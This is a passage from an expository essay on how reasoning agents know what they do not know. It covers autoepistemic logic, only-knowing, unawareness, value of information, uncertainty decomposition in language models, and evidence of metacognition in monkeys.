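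For a real program, the argument can also go wrong at line 2, because the belief might follow from the others by a route the program has not found. Moore's agent does not have this problem, because he gave it unlimited time and memory. He offered the logic as a standard that rational agents should approach as their resources grow, not as a description of any finite agent.

Even an ideal agent's premises may not settle what it should believe. Suppose its premises are "if I do not believe that Ann has the keys, Bob has them" and "if I do not believe that Bob has the keys, Ann has them". The agent can believe that Bob has the keys and hold no belief about Ann, or the reverse, and either set of beliefs meets all the conditions. If its only premise is "if I do not believe that it will rain, it will rain", no set of beliefs meets them. An agent that did not believe it will rain would have to infer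 that it will, but once it held that belief, the premise would no longer support it.

An agent that assumes it is infallible has an even worse problem. If its premises include "whatever I believe is true", it can adopt any belief, observe that it holds the belief, and use the premise to justify it.

### Saying "this is all I know"

In Moore's logic, the step from "*B* is not among my beliefs" to "I do not believe *B*" depends on the agent's complete set of beliefs, which its premises do not mention. Hector Levesque's logic in *All I Know* (1987) can express this missing information in a sentence stating that a certain proposition is the *only* thing the agent believes. The agent's ignorance then follows from that sentence by ordinary deduction.

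*Multi-Agent Only Knowing* (Halpern and Lakemeyer, 2000) explains how the operator works. As in Moore's theory of action, the agent considers some worlds possible, given what it knows, and has ruled out the others. It knows *at least* *p* if *p* is true in every world it considers possible. It knows *at most* *p* if it has not ruled out any world where *p* is true. It knows *only* *p* if both hold, and then the worlds it considers possible are exactly those where *p* is true.

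A case with two sentences shows the difference. Let *p* be "Mike is at work" and *q* be "Mike's number ends in 7". There are four possible worlds, because each sentence can be true or false. If all we are told is that the assistant knows *p*, it has ruled out the two worlds where Mike is not at work, but it may have ruled out more. Leaving aside contradictory beliefs, three states of knowledge fit the description:

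| Worlds the assistant considers possible | Does it know whether *q*? |
|---|---|
| *p* and *q*; *p* and not *q* | No |
| *p* and *q* | Yes, it knows *q* |
| *p* and not *q* | Yes, it knows that *q* is false |

So knowing *p* leaves it open whether the assistant knows *q*. If the assistant knows *only* *p*, the first row is the only one left, so it knows neither that *q* is true nor that *q* is false. The operator also counts as knowledge whatever the assistant could work out from what it knows. For example, if all it knows is *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", it also knows *q*, because the only world where both are true is the one where *p* and *q* hold. This is so even though no entry in its memory consists of *q* alone.

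Levesque's operator represents a knowledge gap cleanly, but "this is all I know" is a strong claim, and a program must replace it every time it learns something. To derive a particular gap from the claim, the program must still check that a certain formula is consistent, because the axiom it relies on applies only then. A program can always do this in propositional logic but not always in first-order logic, because Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide validity for every first-order formula.

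### The cost, and a cheaper notion of knowing

Even in propositional logic, the checking can take a long time. Davis and Morgenstern noted that deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises is co-NP-complete. Every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst cases. Autoepistemic logic is harder still. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that deciding whether a set of premises supports any acceptable set of beliefs is one level higher on the standard scale of difficulty. As far as anyone knows, this problem would remain hard even for a machine that could instantly answer ordinary questions of propositional logic.

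People find the same task easy. They can answer at once when asked whether pigs have wings. Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, took this as evidence that the standard logics are wrong to count an agent as knowing whatever follows from its beliefs. They counted an agent as knowing only what it can retrieve almost immediately, with very little inference. By this definition, most educated people know that Egypt is nearer the equator than Finland, but most do not know that 28 is the sum of its proper divisors, even though they can work it out. A program can therefore discover that it does not know something by asking itself and getting no quick answer. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990) had already taken a related approach to the older brother example. It described a working program that reasons in time, so it can consult what it has concluded so far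 instead of everything it might ever conclude.

If knowing something means being able to retrieve it, a program can easily conclude that it does not know something. But "I cannot retrieve it" does not imply "it is false", so the program needs further grounds to conclude that. Morbini and Schubert thought it absurd to assume that one would know about every winged creature. They gave their program, EPILOG, narrower premises: it is familiar with pigs, wings are a major body part, and if a familiar kind of animal has a major body part, EPILOG knows that it does. EPILOG looked for a belief that pigs have wings, found none, and answered "NO with probability 1". The premises do not justify that certainty, and Morbini and Schubert intended to treat such conclusions as uncertain. Asked whether thrips, which are tiny insects, have wings, a respondent without the premise about familiarity should say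 "I don't know". A respondent should also say this when asked whether pigs have an appendix, because an appendix is not a major body part.

This comparison is relevant to McCarthy's claim about beliefs about beliefs. A timetable program that answers "no such flight" whenever a search comes back empty needs no second-order belief, and the criterion of economy gives no reason to ascribe one. A program that answers "no" about pigs and "I don't know" about thrips, after equally empty searches, does so because of what it believes about the extent of its own knowledge. An observer would have trouble explaining the different answers without ascribing those beliefs to the program.

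A program must also decide when to stop thinking. McCarthy had asked how people know, without trying, that no amount of reasoning will tell them whether Bill Clinton is sitting down at this moment. Morbini and Schubert suggested that people try to sketch a plan for finding the answer and notice that they have no ideas. People also know that posture changes unpredictably, so only observation or a live report will reveal it. The conclusion depends on what else they know. If a mathematician at the same event as Clinton says by telephone that he is sitting if and only if the square root of 123,454,321 is a whole number containing a 1, thinking becomes worthwhile. The root is 11,111, so Clinton is sitting. This approach replaces McCarthy's proof with a judgement about whether further thought is likely to help. The judgement can be wrong, but a program can make it quickly enough to be useful.

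### How people infer answers from not remembering

Psychologists had found people reasoning this way before logicians formalised it. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975), Allan Collins, Eleanor Warnock, Nelleke Aiello and Mark Miller studied how people answer questions when they have no stored answer. One common strategy was the lack-of-knowledge inference, in which a person concludes that something is false because they would have known about it if it were true. Someone who knows a lot about a country and has never heard of it producing oil will say that it probably doesn't. The same person may decline to answer about a minor crop, because the country could grow it without their having heard of it. Collins and colleagues worked on building such strategies into SCHOLAR, a program that taught South American geography.

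Dedre Gentner and Collins followed this with experiments published in 1981. People drew the inference more readily when the event would have been important and when they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. Morbini and Schubert later gave EPILOG two similar premises. The experiments concern how people reach a "no" and do not establish how often that answer is correct. Someone who overestimates their expertise will be too quick to conclude, from not remembering an event, that it did not happen.

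### Gaps that a system has no concept of

All these methods begin with a question that the program can state. Suppose an office telephone requires a code for an outside line, and the assistant has never encountered such codes. It dials Mike's full number correctly but fails to reach him. It does not know the code and cannot list it as something to find out, because it has no term for such a code. This condition is unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent knows the possibilities but not which one is true.

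Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave a logic for this lack of awareness in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988). They gave each agent a list, in each possible world, of the sentences it is aware of. An agent *implicitly* believes whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with its beliefs. It *explicitly* believes a sentence only if the sentence is also on its list. If no sentence about outside-line codes is on the assistant's list, the assistant has no explicit beliefs about them, not even that it does not know one. Negative introspection therefore fails for explicit belief, however well the agent reasons. The logic describes this condition but does not explain it, because the designer decides what goes on each list.

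The lists turn out to be more than a convenience. Three economists, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that possible worlds alone cannot do the job. In a standard model, the things an agent can know are sets of worlds, so two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds count as one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini asked for three modest properties:

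- An agent that is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of some particular thing.
- An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the assistant is unaware of the code. By the third property, it is also unaware of its unawareness of the code. The first property then implies that the assistant does not know that it does not know of its unawareness. But by the second property, there is no world in which it knows of its unawareness. The statement "the assistant does not know of its unawareness" is therefore true in every world, which in a standard model makes it the same as any trivial truth, such as that it is either raining or not. So the assistant fails to know a trivial truth.

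If agents know all trivial truths, as these models usually assume, this is a contradiction, so no agent is ever unaware of anything. If we drop that assumption and require only that agents know whatever follows from what they know, an agent that fails to know one trivial truth knows nothing, because trivial truths follow from everything. Neither result fits an assistant that knows Mike's number and has never heard of outside-line codes. Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids both results because its lists contain sentences, and an agent can be aware of one sentence but not of another that is true in the same worlds.

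The second property concerns particular things, so an agent may still suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. Suppose an assistant dials a number correctly but the call keeps failing. If it has no concept of an outside-line code, it cannot look one up, but it can ask the user whether there is anything else it should know about this telephone. The reply might supply both the concept and the code.

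## The case that uncertainty about the world is enough

The decision theorist's assistant can decide whether to look for Mike's number using only probabilities about telephones and directories, such as how likely each possible number is to be his, along with one value for a completed call and another for the time and effort of a look-up. It works out how well it can expect to do with and without the look-up, then takes the better option.

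### What an observation is worth

Let *s* stand for a possible state of the world, *P*(*s*) for its probability, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of action *a* in that state. An agent that acts at once picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is worth

max over *a* of Σ*s* *P*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Suppose it can first make an observation, whose possible results are *e*. After each result it will update its probabilities and pick the action that is then best. It does not yet know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

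Σ*e* *P*(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ*s* *P*(*s* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*)].

The value of information is the second quantity minus the first, and the agent should make the observation if that value exceeds the cost. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the calculation in 1966.

In the telephone case, let a completed call be worth 1 and a wrong number 0. The assistant remembers a number for Mike and gives it probability *p* of being right. A directory is right 95% of the time, whether or not the remembered number is right, and consulting it subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome. Dialling from memory has an expected value of *p*. Looking the number up and dialling what the directory lists has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. So the assistant should look the number up if *p* is below 0.85.

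At *p* = 0.6 the directory raises the chance of reaching Mike by 0.35, well above the cost. At *p* = 0.9 it raises the chance by only 0.05, which is below the cost, so the assistant should dial without looking. Above 0.95 the directory is worth nothing even at zero cost, because memory would be more likely to be right if the two disagreed, and the assistant would dial the remembered number whatever the directory said.

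Under this calculation, free information never has negative value. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out. Let *f*(*a*, *e*) be the part of action *a*'s expected payoff that comes from cases where the observation has result *e*. An agent that does not look must choose one action for all the results. An agent that looks can choose a different action for each result, or the same one every time if that is best. Therefore

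Σ*e* [max over *a* of *f*(*a*, *e*)] ≥ max over *a* of [Σ*e* *f*(*a*, *e*)].

The two sides are equal only if the same action is best whatever the result. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved much the same thing in a short note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931.

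Good was answering A. J. Ayer's puzzle about evidence that a person already has. Ayer imagined a bettor who can calculate one probability that the horse Eclipse will win from the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another from everything they know about the race. He asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good's theorem is about gathering new evidence, but Torsell explains that Good also applied it to existing evidence by treating that evidence as a record and consulting it as another observation. This helps the decision theorist's case, because an assistant can then treat its own memory like a directory, as something in the world that takes resources to consult.

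The proof assumes that looking uses no resources and doesn't affect whether any action succeeds, and that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and then chooses the best action. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without these assumptions. For instance, a candidate who looks up an answer during a closed-book exam may do worse for having looked.

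### Plans with several observations

An agent that considers one observation at a time can miss the value of two together. Suppose Mike's number is on a sheet in cipher, and the key is in another drawer. Neither is useful without the other. Young (2026) gives the smallest such case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Two hidden digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor reports whether they differ. The report alone gives no information about the second digit, but an agent that has the report can work out the second digit once it learns the first.

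To handle such cases, planners use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely each observation is in each state, and the reward for each action. The agent never sees the state directly. It keeps a probability for every state, and researchers call this set of probabilities *b* its belief state. With *n* steps left, the best it can expect is

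*V*ₙ(*b*) = max over *a* of [Σ*s* *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ*o* *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′)],

where *R* is the reward, *o* is an observation, and *b*′ is the belief state after doing *a* and observing *o*.

A standard teaching example puts a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1, and the agent hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening either has an expected reward of −45. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. So the agent listens until it has enough evidence to open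 a door. It chooses to listen because of the reward it can get afterwards, without anyone having labelled listening as a way to gain knowledge.

An agent can choose a plan without considering its own later probabilities, *b*′, even though the equation refers to them and so seems to involve beliefs about beliefs. Like the planner that could check "read the paper, then dial what it says" against every combination of the safe, the agent can compare complete plans that specify what to do after every possible observation, weighting each plan's payoffs by its present probabilities for the states of the world. In the telephone case, "look it up and dial what the directory lists" has a payoff of 0.9 if the directory is right and −0.1 if it is wrong, which averages 0.85. This calculation does not depend on what the assistant will believe after reading the directory.

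Planning without beliefs about beliefs uses fewer concepts but takes more computation. With three actions, two possible observations and five steps, there are 3³¹ plans, more than 600 trillion. A planner that reasons about its future belief states can ignore most of them, because the same next move is best after any two histories that lead to the same probabilities. The example therefore counts against the strict reading of McCarthy's claim, that beliefs about beliefs are indispensable, and gives some support to the modest reading, that they help.

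### Two coins with the same probability

A single probability may not show how much an agent has left to learn. Suppose an agent has two coins, and correctly predicting the next toss of either is worth 1. The agent treats every bias as equally likely for the first coin and is fairly sure that the second is close to fair. Statisticians write these two states as Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50). With Beta(*m*, *n*), the probability of heads is *m*/(*m* + *n*), and seeing a head adds 1 to *m* while a tail adds 1 to *n*.

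Both coins have a 0.5 probability of heads. If the agent sees one toss of the first coin, it should bet on the same face again, and its chance of being right rises to 2/3, a gain of about 0.167. With the second coin, the chance rises only to 51/101, a gain of about 0.005. If watching a toss costs 0.05, the agent should pay to watch the first coin but not the second. An agent that stored only "0.5" for each coin could not make this choice. It seems to need a second number, either a probability about its probability or a measure of how well it knows the first number.

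Judea Pearl (1987) replied in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that an ordinary model of the coin already contains this information. He imagined a coin from a crooked gambler's basement. It is fair with probability 0.8, loaded to land heads 60% of the time with probability 0.1, and loaded to land heads 40% of the time with probability 0.1. The overall probability of heads is 0.5. The model also shows how far that figure would move if the agent learned which kind of coin it had, so the agent does not need to store a separate measure of its doubt.

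In another of Pearl's examples, a defective machine produces coins of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and the rest are fair. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one head, it rises to 0.99. If the second toss is a tail, the coin must be fair and the probability returns to 0.5, but further tosses no longer change it.

The same information appears in probabilities for sequences of tosses:

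| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Heads on the second toss, after a head | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Heads on both tosses | 0.333 | 0.252 |

Every entry is the probability of an observable event. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, proved that one can always replace higher-order probabilities with ordinary probabilities for combinations of events. The objection is therefore right that one number per coin is too few, but the missing numbers can be about coins rather than about beliefs.

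Pearl tied confidence to possible causes, such as a loaded coin, rather than to the observations an agent expects to make. He gave a medical example to show why. A patient has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, given what the doctor knows so far, and refuses to answer any questions. Further questioning won't change the figure, but the doctor is no more confident in it than with a patient who would answer. The refusal does, however, reduce the value of asking to zero. An agent deciding whether to ask needs to know what it could learn, which it can't work out from its degree of doubt alone.

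Pearl's argument gives less support than it may seem to the view that an agent needs no beliefs about its own mind. He defended the expression *P*[*P*(*A*) = *p*] by treating "*P*(*A*) = *p*" as a report of a mental event: the agent assessed *A* and arrived at *p*. A probability about a probability is then about the agent. Pearl showed that the agent needs no special notation for it and can calculate it from a model of the world. Whether the agent must calculate it at all is a separate question, and the decision about the coins does not require it.

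### Uncertainty that an observation can remove

Researchers call the uncertainty that an agent could remove with more information epistemic, or reducible, and the rest aleatoric, or irreducible. Entropy can measure this split for the coins. It is 1 bit when an outcome has probability 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit for each coin. Learning the exact bias would remove about 0.28 bits of it on average for the first coin and about 0.007 for the second.

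"Could remove" depends on what the agent can observe. Young proves this with an example in which a hidden digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the digit. In another place, the label is the digit itself. More training data will never help predict the label there, but a single observation from that second place reveals it. The standard measure counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, but a common definition does not, because it requires that more training data would remove the uncertainty. Similarly, an assistant could read a directory forever without finding an unlisted number that Mike could tell it in a second. The value-of-information formula avoids the problem because it measures the value of a particular observation.

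A trained predictor has a harder task than an agent given a model of the coin. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that assigns a 50% probability to heads. It may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. Its predictions match the frequencies in both cases, and training data with only one toss per coin is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

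Their solution is to train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see the first while it predicts the second. A model that knows the coin is fair gains nothing from the first toss. If the first answer helps, there was something the model did not know. For an answer *y*, they measure the gap as

*P*(*y*) × [*P*(second answer is *y* | first answer is *y*) − *P*(*y*)].

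For the Beta(1,1) coin this is 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5) = 1/12, the variance of a bias that is equally likely to take any value. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model that predicts pairs with the right frequencies also gets this variance right on average over the cases it cannot tell apart. The method therefore uses data to recover the joint probabilities in the table above.

This approach needs the second answer, however. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model given only one answer per input can estimate its total uncertainty, but cannot separate missing knowledge from randomness in the data without assumptions about how the data arose. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) extend the guarantee to larger sets of answers, and say their main limitation is that they need several independent labels per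 case. Crowd-workers can supply these for pictures, but ordinary text rarely comes with them.

For language models, researchers have mostly relied on proxies for epistemic uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) counts a small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if a larger model is confident there. When the larger model is also unsure, the token may be unpredictable, or both models may lack the relevant knowledge. Other methods sample several answers and treat disagreement among them as a sign of missing knowledge.

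Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested such methods on six language models. They compared pairs of questions and scored each method by how often it gave the higher uncertainty to the question on which the model was further from the true answers, so 0.5 is chance. On trivia questions with one right answer, a method that measures disagreement among sampled answers scored 0.73 to 0.91. On questions with several right answers, such as naming one essential component of fire, it scored 0.52 to 0.59 on one dataset and 0.57 to 0.67 on another. A method that measures disagreement among three different models scored at least 0.85 on the trivia questions but about 0.5 on the first of those datasets. They estimated the true spread of answers from how often each one occurs in Wikipedia, which is a debatable standard. But they also proved that no function of a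 model's answer probabilities alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the same probabilities could match the true spread of answers exactly or be far from it, depending on what the world is like.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an agent needs when it decides whether to ask. When a user types "Who won the race?", learning which race they mean would remove some of the uncertainty. The paper defines this part as the expected loss of the best possible prediction before the clarification minus the expected loss after it. This is again the value of information, with predictions as the actions. A better model would remove a second part of the uncertainty, and nothing would remove the third.

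To estimate the first part, they had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of each input, then compared smaller models' answers to each clarification. The estimate ranked incomplete inputs above complete ones 77 to 79% of the time when they had deleted the key passage from a text, and 60 to 67% of the time for ambiguous questions. Total uncertainty did almost as well on the deleted passages (73 to 78%) but no better than chance on the ambiguous questions. So separating the kinds of uncertainty can help a system decide when to ask, although here a stronger outside model had to supply the possible meanings.

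*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds in which the exact probability of each outcome can be calculated, such as a 12.3% chance that a certain company defaults. It compares 16 models' stated probabilities with the exact ones, but does not test whether a model can identify the facts it would need to make a better prediction. In the company example, most of the uncertainty comes from facts that the designers left out of the memo the model reads. A model that can only read the memo cannot reduce that uncertainty, but one that could request the company's accounts could reduce part of it.

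### When silence is evidence

Good's theorem assumes that agents update correctly. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) shows how information can make an agent worse off if it updates incorrectly. The paper's example has three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 in *b* and loses 1 in the other two. In *b* the agent knows that the state is *b*. In *a* it can rule out *c* but not *b*, and in *c* it can rule out *a* but not *b*.

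In a telephone version, Mike could be at the warehouse (*a*), at his desk (*b*) or at lunch (*c*), and the bet is a call to his desk. If he is at his desk, a light on the assistant's panel comes on. If he is at the warehouse, the assistant learns only that he is not at lunch. If he is at lunch, it learns only that he is not at the warehouse.

Suppose Mike is at the warehouse. The assistant compares the desk (3/7) with the warehouse (2/7), concludes that he is at his desk with probability 3/5, and calls. It also calls when he is at lunch, by the same arithmetic, and when he is at his desk, because it sees the light. So it always calls, and its expected payoff is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. Without any information, it would have calculated that calling had an expected payoff of −1/7 and declined, for a payoff of 0.

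The assistant never reasons "if he were at his desk, I would know". If it did, it would take the dark panel as proof that Mike is elsewhere and call only when he is at his desk, for an expected payoff of 3/7. Moore uses this missing step in his argument about his older brother. The assistant's failure is one of negative introspection, since in *a* it does not know that the state is *b* and does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

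That failure alone does not make information harmful. Another of Geanakoplos's examples has two equally likely states. In the first the agent knows which state it is in, and in the second it cannot tell. A bet wins 1 in the first state and loses 2 in the second. The agent again fails to learn from silence, but it bets in the first state and declines in the second, so it expects to gain 1/2, compared with 0 if it had no information.

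Geanakoplos proved exactly which conditions keep information from making an agent worse off. The agent must never rule out the true state. Whenever it knows something, it must know it in every state it considers possible. And any two of its sets of possibilities must either have no state in common or fit one inside the other. The losing agent breaks this last condition, because {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} overlap in *b* and neither contains the other. Together with the first two conditions, full negative introspection is sufficient but not necessary.

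A decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that the assistant needs beliefs about its beliefs. The panel light is part of the world, so the assistant's model can include it, along with the fact that it comes on whenever Mike is at his desk. If the assistant sees that the light is off, it updates on this like any other observation and assigns probability 0 to Mike being at his desk, without considering what it knows.

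This reply is weaker when the missing signal is a memory. Moore had no instrument to check for an older brother. He noticed that he had no belief in one, which is a fact about his own mind. One can follow Good and call this the result of consulting a record, but a system that learns from finding nothing in the record must somehow represent that it found nothing and have some idea of what the record would otherwise contain. If the record holds the system's beliefs, it is natural to describe this as a second-order belief.

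### Is "my remembered number is right" about the world?

The telephone calculation used *p*, the probability that the remembered number is right. There is a good case that this is a first-order belief. If the assistant remembers 321-1234, the remembered number is right exactly when Mike's number is 321-1234. The assistant can replace "my remembered number" with the digits, which leaves a claim about Mike's telephone number. The rule to look the number up when *p* is below 0.85 works equally well with this version, so McCarthy's criterion of economy gives no reason to ascribe anything more.

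The opposing case considers a decision the assistant makes before recalling any digits. Suppose it must decide whether to bring the directory to a meeting where someone may ask for any of a hundred numbers. It has no digits to substitute yet, so it has to estimate how often its memory will produce a number and how often that number will be right. If it then finds that four of the last ten numbers it recalled were wrong, it should lower its confidence in the others, including Mike's. It has learned about the reliability of its memory, since those errors don't show that Mike's number has changed.

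The decision theorist can treat the memory as an instrument with an error rate, like the directory. This seems right for a program that keeps its telephone numbers in a separate database, which is no more part of its mind than the stuck valve in McCarthy's house was part of the heating controller's. It is less convincing if the stored numbers *are* the system's beliefs about telephones, because an estimate of how often they are right is then an estimate of how reliable the system's own beliefs are. Such an estimate is a second-order belief by definition, whatever notation the designer uses.

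The formula takes *p* as an input. A designer may set it, or the system may learn it from the results of past calls, with or without self-knowledge. An assistant that gives every remembered number a 0.95 probability of being correct will never open the directory, even if half its numbers are out of date.

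## The case that asking needs no thought about oneself

An assistant that lacks Mike's number may simply ask "What is Mike's number?" The question is about Mike and his telephone, not the assistant. Yet people usually explain it by saying that the asker does not know the number and wants to, which ascribes to the asker a belief and a desire about its own knowledge. If this explanation is right, anything that sincerely asks a question has second-order states, and McCarthy's claim holds for creatures much simpler than a planner. Philosophers have debated the explanation mainly by asking what curiosity is, and psychologists have looked for evidence in animals that can search for information or decline a test.

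### Wanting to know, and wondering

Several philosophers have described curiosity as a desire for knowledge or for true beliefs. *Curious to Know* (Haziza 2022) defends a version in which being curious who won a game is an intrinsic desire to come to know who won. The word "intrinsic" excludes someone who checks whether a pharmacy is open only because they need medicine. A stronger desire can override curiosity. People who learn that looking inside a box will kill them may be curious about its contents and still leave it shut. Part of Haziza's evidence is that it sounds contradictory to say that one is curious why dogs bark but has no desire to know why.

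If Haziza is right, curiosity is second-order, because the curious person wants to *know* something. An assistant that wants a number only to make a call is not curious in Haziza's sense, but its desire seems second-order too, because it still wants to know the number.

As an alternative, Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that wondering and curiosity are question-directed attitudes, meaning that their content is a question. The content of a belief is a proposition, such as that Mike's number ends in 7, while the content of wondering may be just "what is Mike's number?" Her main argument was that very simple creatures seem to be curious, although few people think such creatures can represent their own knowledge. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, argued in 2018 that questioning is a basic attitude in humans and other animals, not one built out of beliefs and desires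 about knowledge.

Friedman still connected wondering with ignorance by proposing a norm that people ought not to wonder about a question when they know the answer. In *Wondering about what you know*, Archer (2018) rejects this norm and argues that attitudes like wondering do more than move people from ignorance to knowledge. Even if Friedman is right, the norm concerns what people know, and they could follow it without having any beliefs about what they know.

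*Curiosity was framed* (Whitcomb, 2010) combines parts of both views. Whitcomb thinks that only knowledge satisfies curiosity, as only nourishment satisfies hunger. A pill that made hungry people feel well fed would not satisfy their hunger, and merely feeling sure of an answer does not satisfy curiosity. Yet a child can be curious without any concept of knowledge. Whitcomb considers whether curiosity might work like thirst. Aristotle wanted H₂O without having the concept of H₂O, because he could think of it as water. But a small child may have no way of thinking about knowledge at all, so Whitcomb concludes that curiosity is a desire whose content is simply a question.

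Haziza replies that this argument underestimates animals. A curious cat investigates until it finds out what it was curious about, so it must somehow detect whether it has the answer. Haziza sees no reason to deny that an agent can have mental states about a condition if it can reliably detect whether the condition holds and acts to bring it about when it does not. On this view, the cat can want to know the answer even without a concept of knowledge.

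Kandefer and Shapiro's telephone program meets this low standard, so it too could want to know Stu's number, although simply lacking the number explains its search just as well as wanting to know it. Haziza's argument makes it harder to rule out second-order desires in animals, but it is not evidence that animals have them.

### Searching without a belief about ignorance

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, collect evidence that infants and animals seek answers to questions about the world. Ten-month-olds who see an object apparently pass through a wall later bang it on a surface, while those who see it apparently hang in the air drop it repeatedly. Each action suits what surprised them, and no one credits infants that young with thoughts about their own knowledge.

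Pigeons and monkeys will also give up part of a reward to learn a few seconds early whether any reward is coming. The information cannot change what they get, so its value in the decision theorist's formula is zero, and something else must motivate the choice. Carruthers and Williams suggest that the motive is a questioning attitude, which starts when an animal fails to recognise or remember something and usually lasts until it acquires a belief that answers the question. A hungry bird that stores food may search its memory for a hiding place, find nothing and begin to forage. The bird forages because it doesn't know where food is, but it need not represent its own ignorance.

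### Monkeys that could decline a memory test

Experiments on rhesus monkeys provide stronger evidence for second-order states. Robert Hampton, a psychologist at Emory University, published the best-known one in 2001 and assessed it alongside others in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009). Metacognition is the usual term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

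In the 2001 experiment, a monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out in a test. Hampton lengthened the wait until the monkeys' accuracy was better than chance but not perfect. On some trials, the monkey could choose whether to take the test after the wait but before the test images appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining the test always earned a less attractive one. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

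The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, so they were declining tests when their memory was relatively poor. They declined more often after longer waits. When Hampton showed no image at the start of a trial, they overwhelmingly declined.

The timing of the choice helps to exclude simpler explanations, which do apply to an experiment from 1995. A dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2100 hertz and another for any tone from 1200 to 2099 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mainly for tones just below 2100 hertz. It might have learned that those particular tones seldom led to a reward. It might have reacted to its own hesitation. Or it might have pressed the third paddle merely because it had no strong urge to press either of the others. Hampton judged five experiments by whether each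 explanation could account for the results:

| Experiment | Learned cues | The animal's own hesitation | Competing urges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys recognising shapes from a list of four (1998) | No | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys declining a test before seeing it (2001) | No | Unlikely | No |
| Monkeys looking for food in tubes (2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
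| Monkeys betting on an answer they have just given (2007) | No | Possible | No |

The tube experiment most resembles the telephone task. The experimenters hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the monkey and sometimes not. Monkeys that had not seen the hiding tended to bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, while those that had seen it usually chose at once. A later experiment gave each of 120 rhesus monkeys a single decision, so they could not learn from repeated trials. If something had blocked their view, the monkeys tended to go to a place from which they could check both hiding spots. They seldom went there when looking could not help.

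Hampton tentatively concluded, by elimination, that introspection was the most likely explanation of the 2001 results. Hampton (2019) later wrote that some monkey metacognition appears to depend on introspection of private mental states. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, lists several further experiments in which monkeys declined more tests after long waits or when they had seen no image, so the behaviour seems well established. But an argument by elimination works only if it considers every serious alternative, and Carruthers and Williams offer another.

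### Having a memory and monitoring it

On Carruthers and Williams's account, the monkey imagines taking the test and imagines declining, then picks whichever seems better. If it still has the image in mind, it expects to succeed. If the image has faded, the guaranteed food seems more attractive. The monkey needs to have a memory, but not to think about whether it has one. In preferring this account, Carruthers and Williams apply much the same standard as McCarthy's criterion of economy.

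The monkey's choice then resembles the assistant's choice between dialling and opening the directory. If a correct answer is worth 1 to an animal and skipping the trial is worth 0.3, the animal should guess when its chance of being right is above 0.3 and skip otherwise. This fits a result with capuchin monkeys, which at first did not use the option to skip well when choosing between two answers, where a guess succeeds half the time. They began to skip difficult trials when experimenters raised the number of answers to six, so that a guess succeeded only about 17% of the time.

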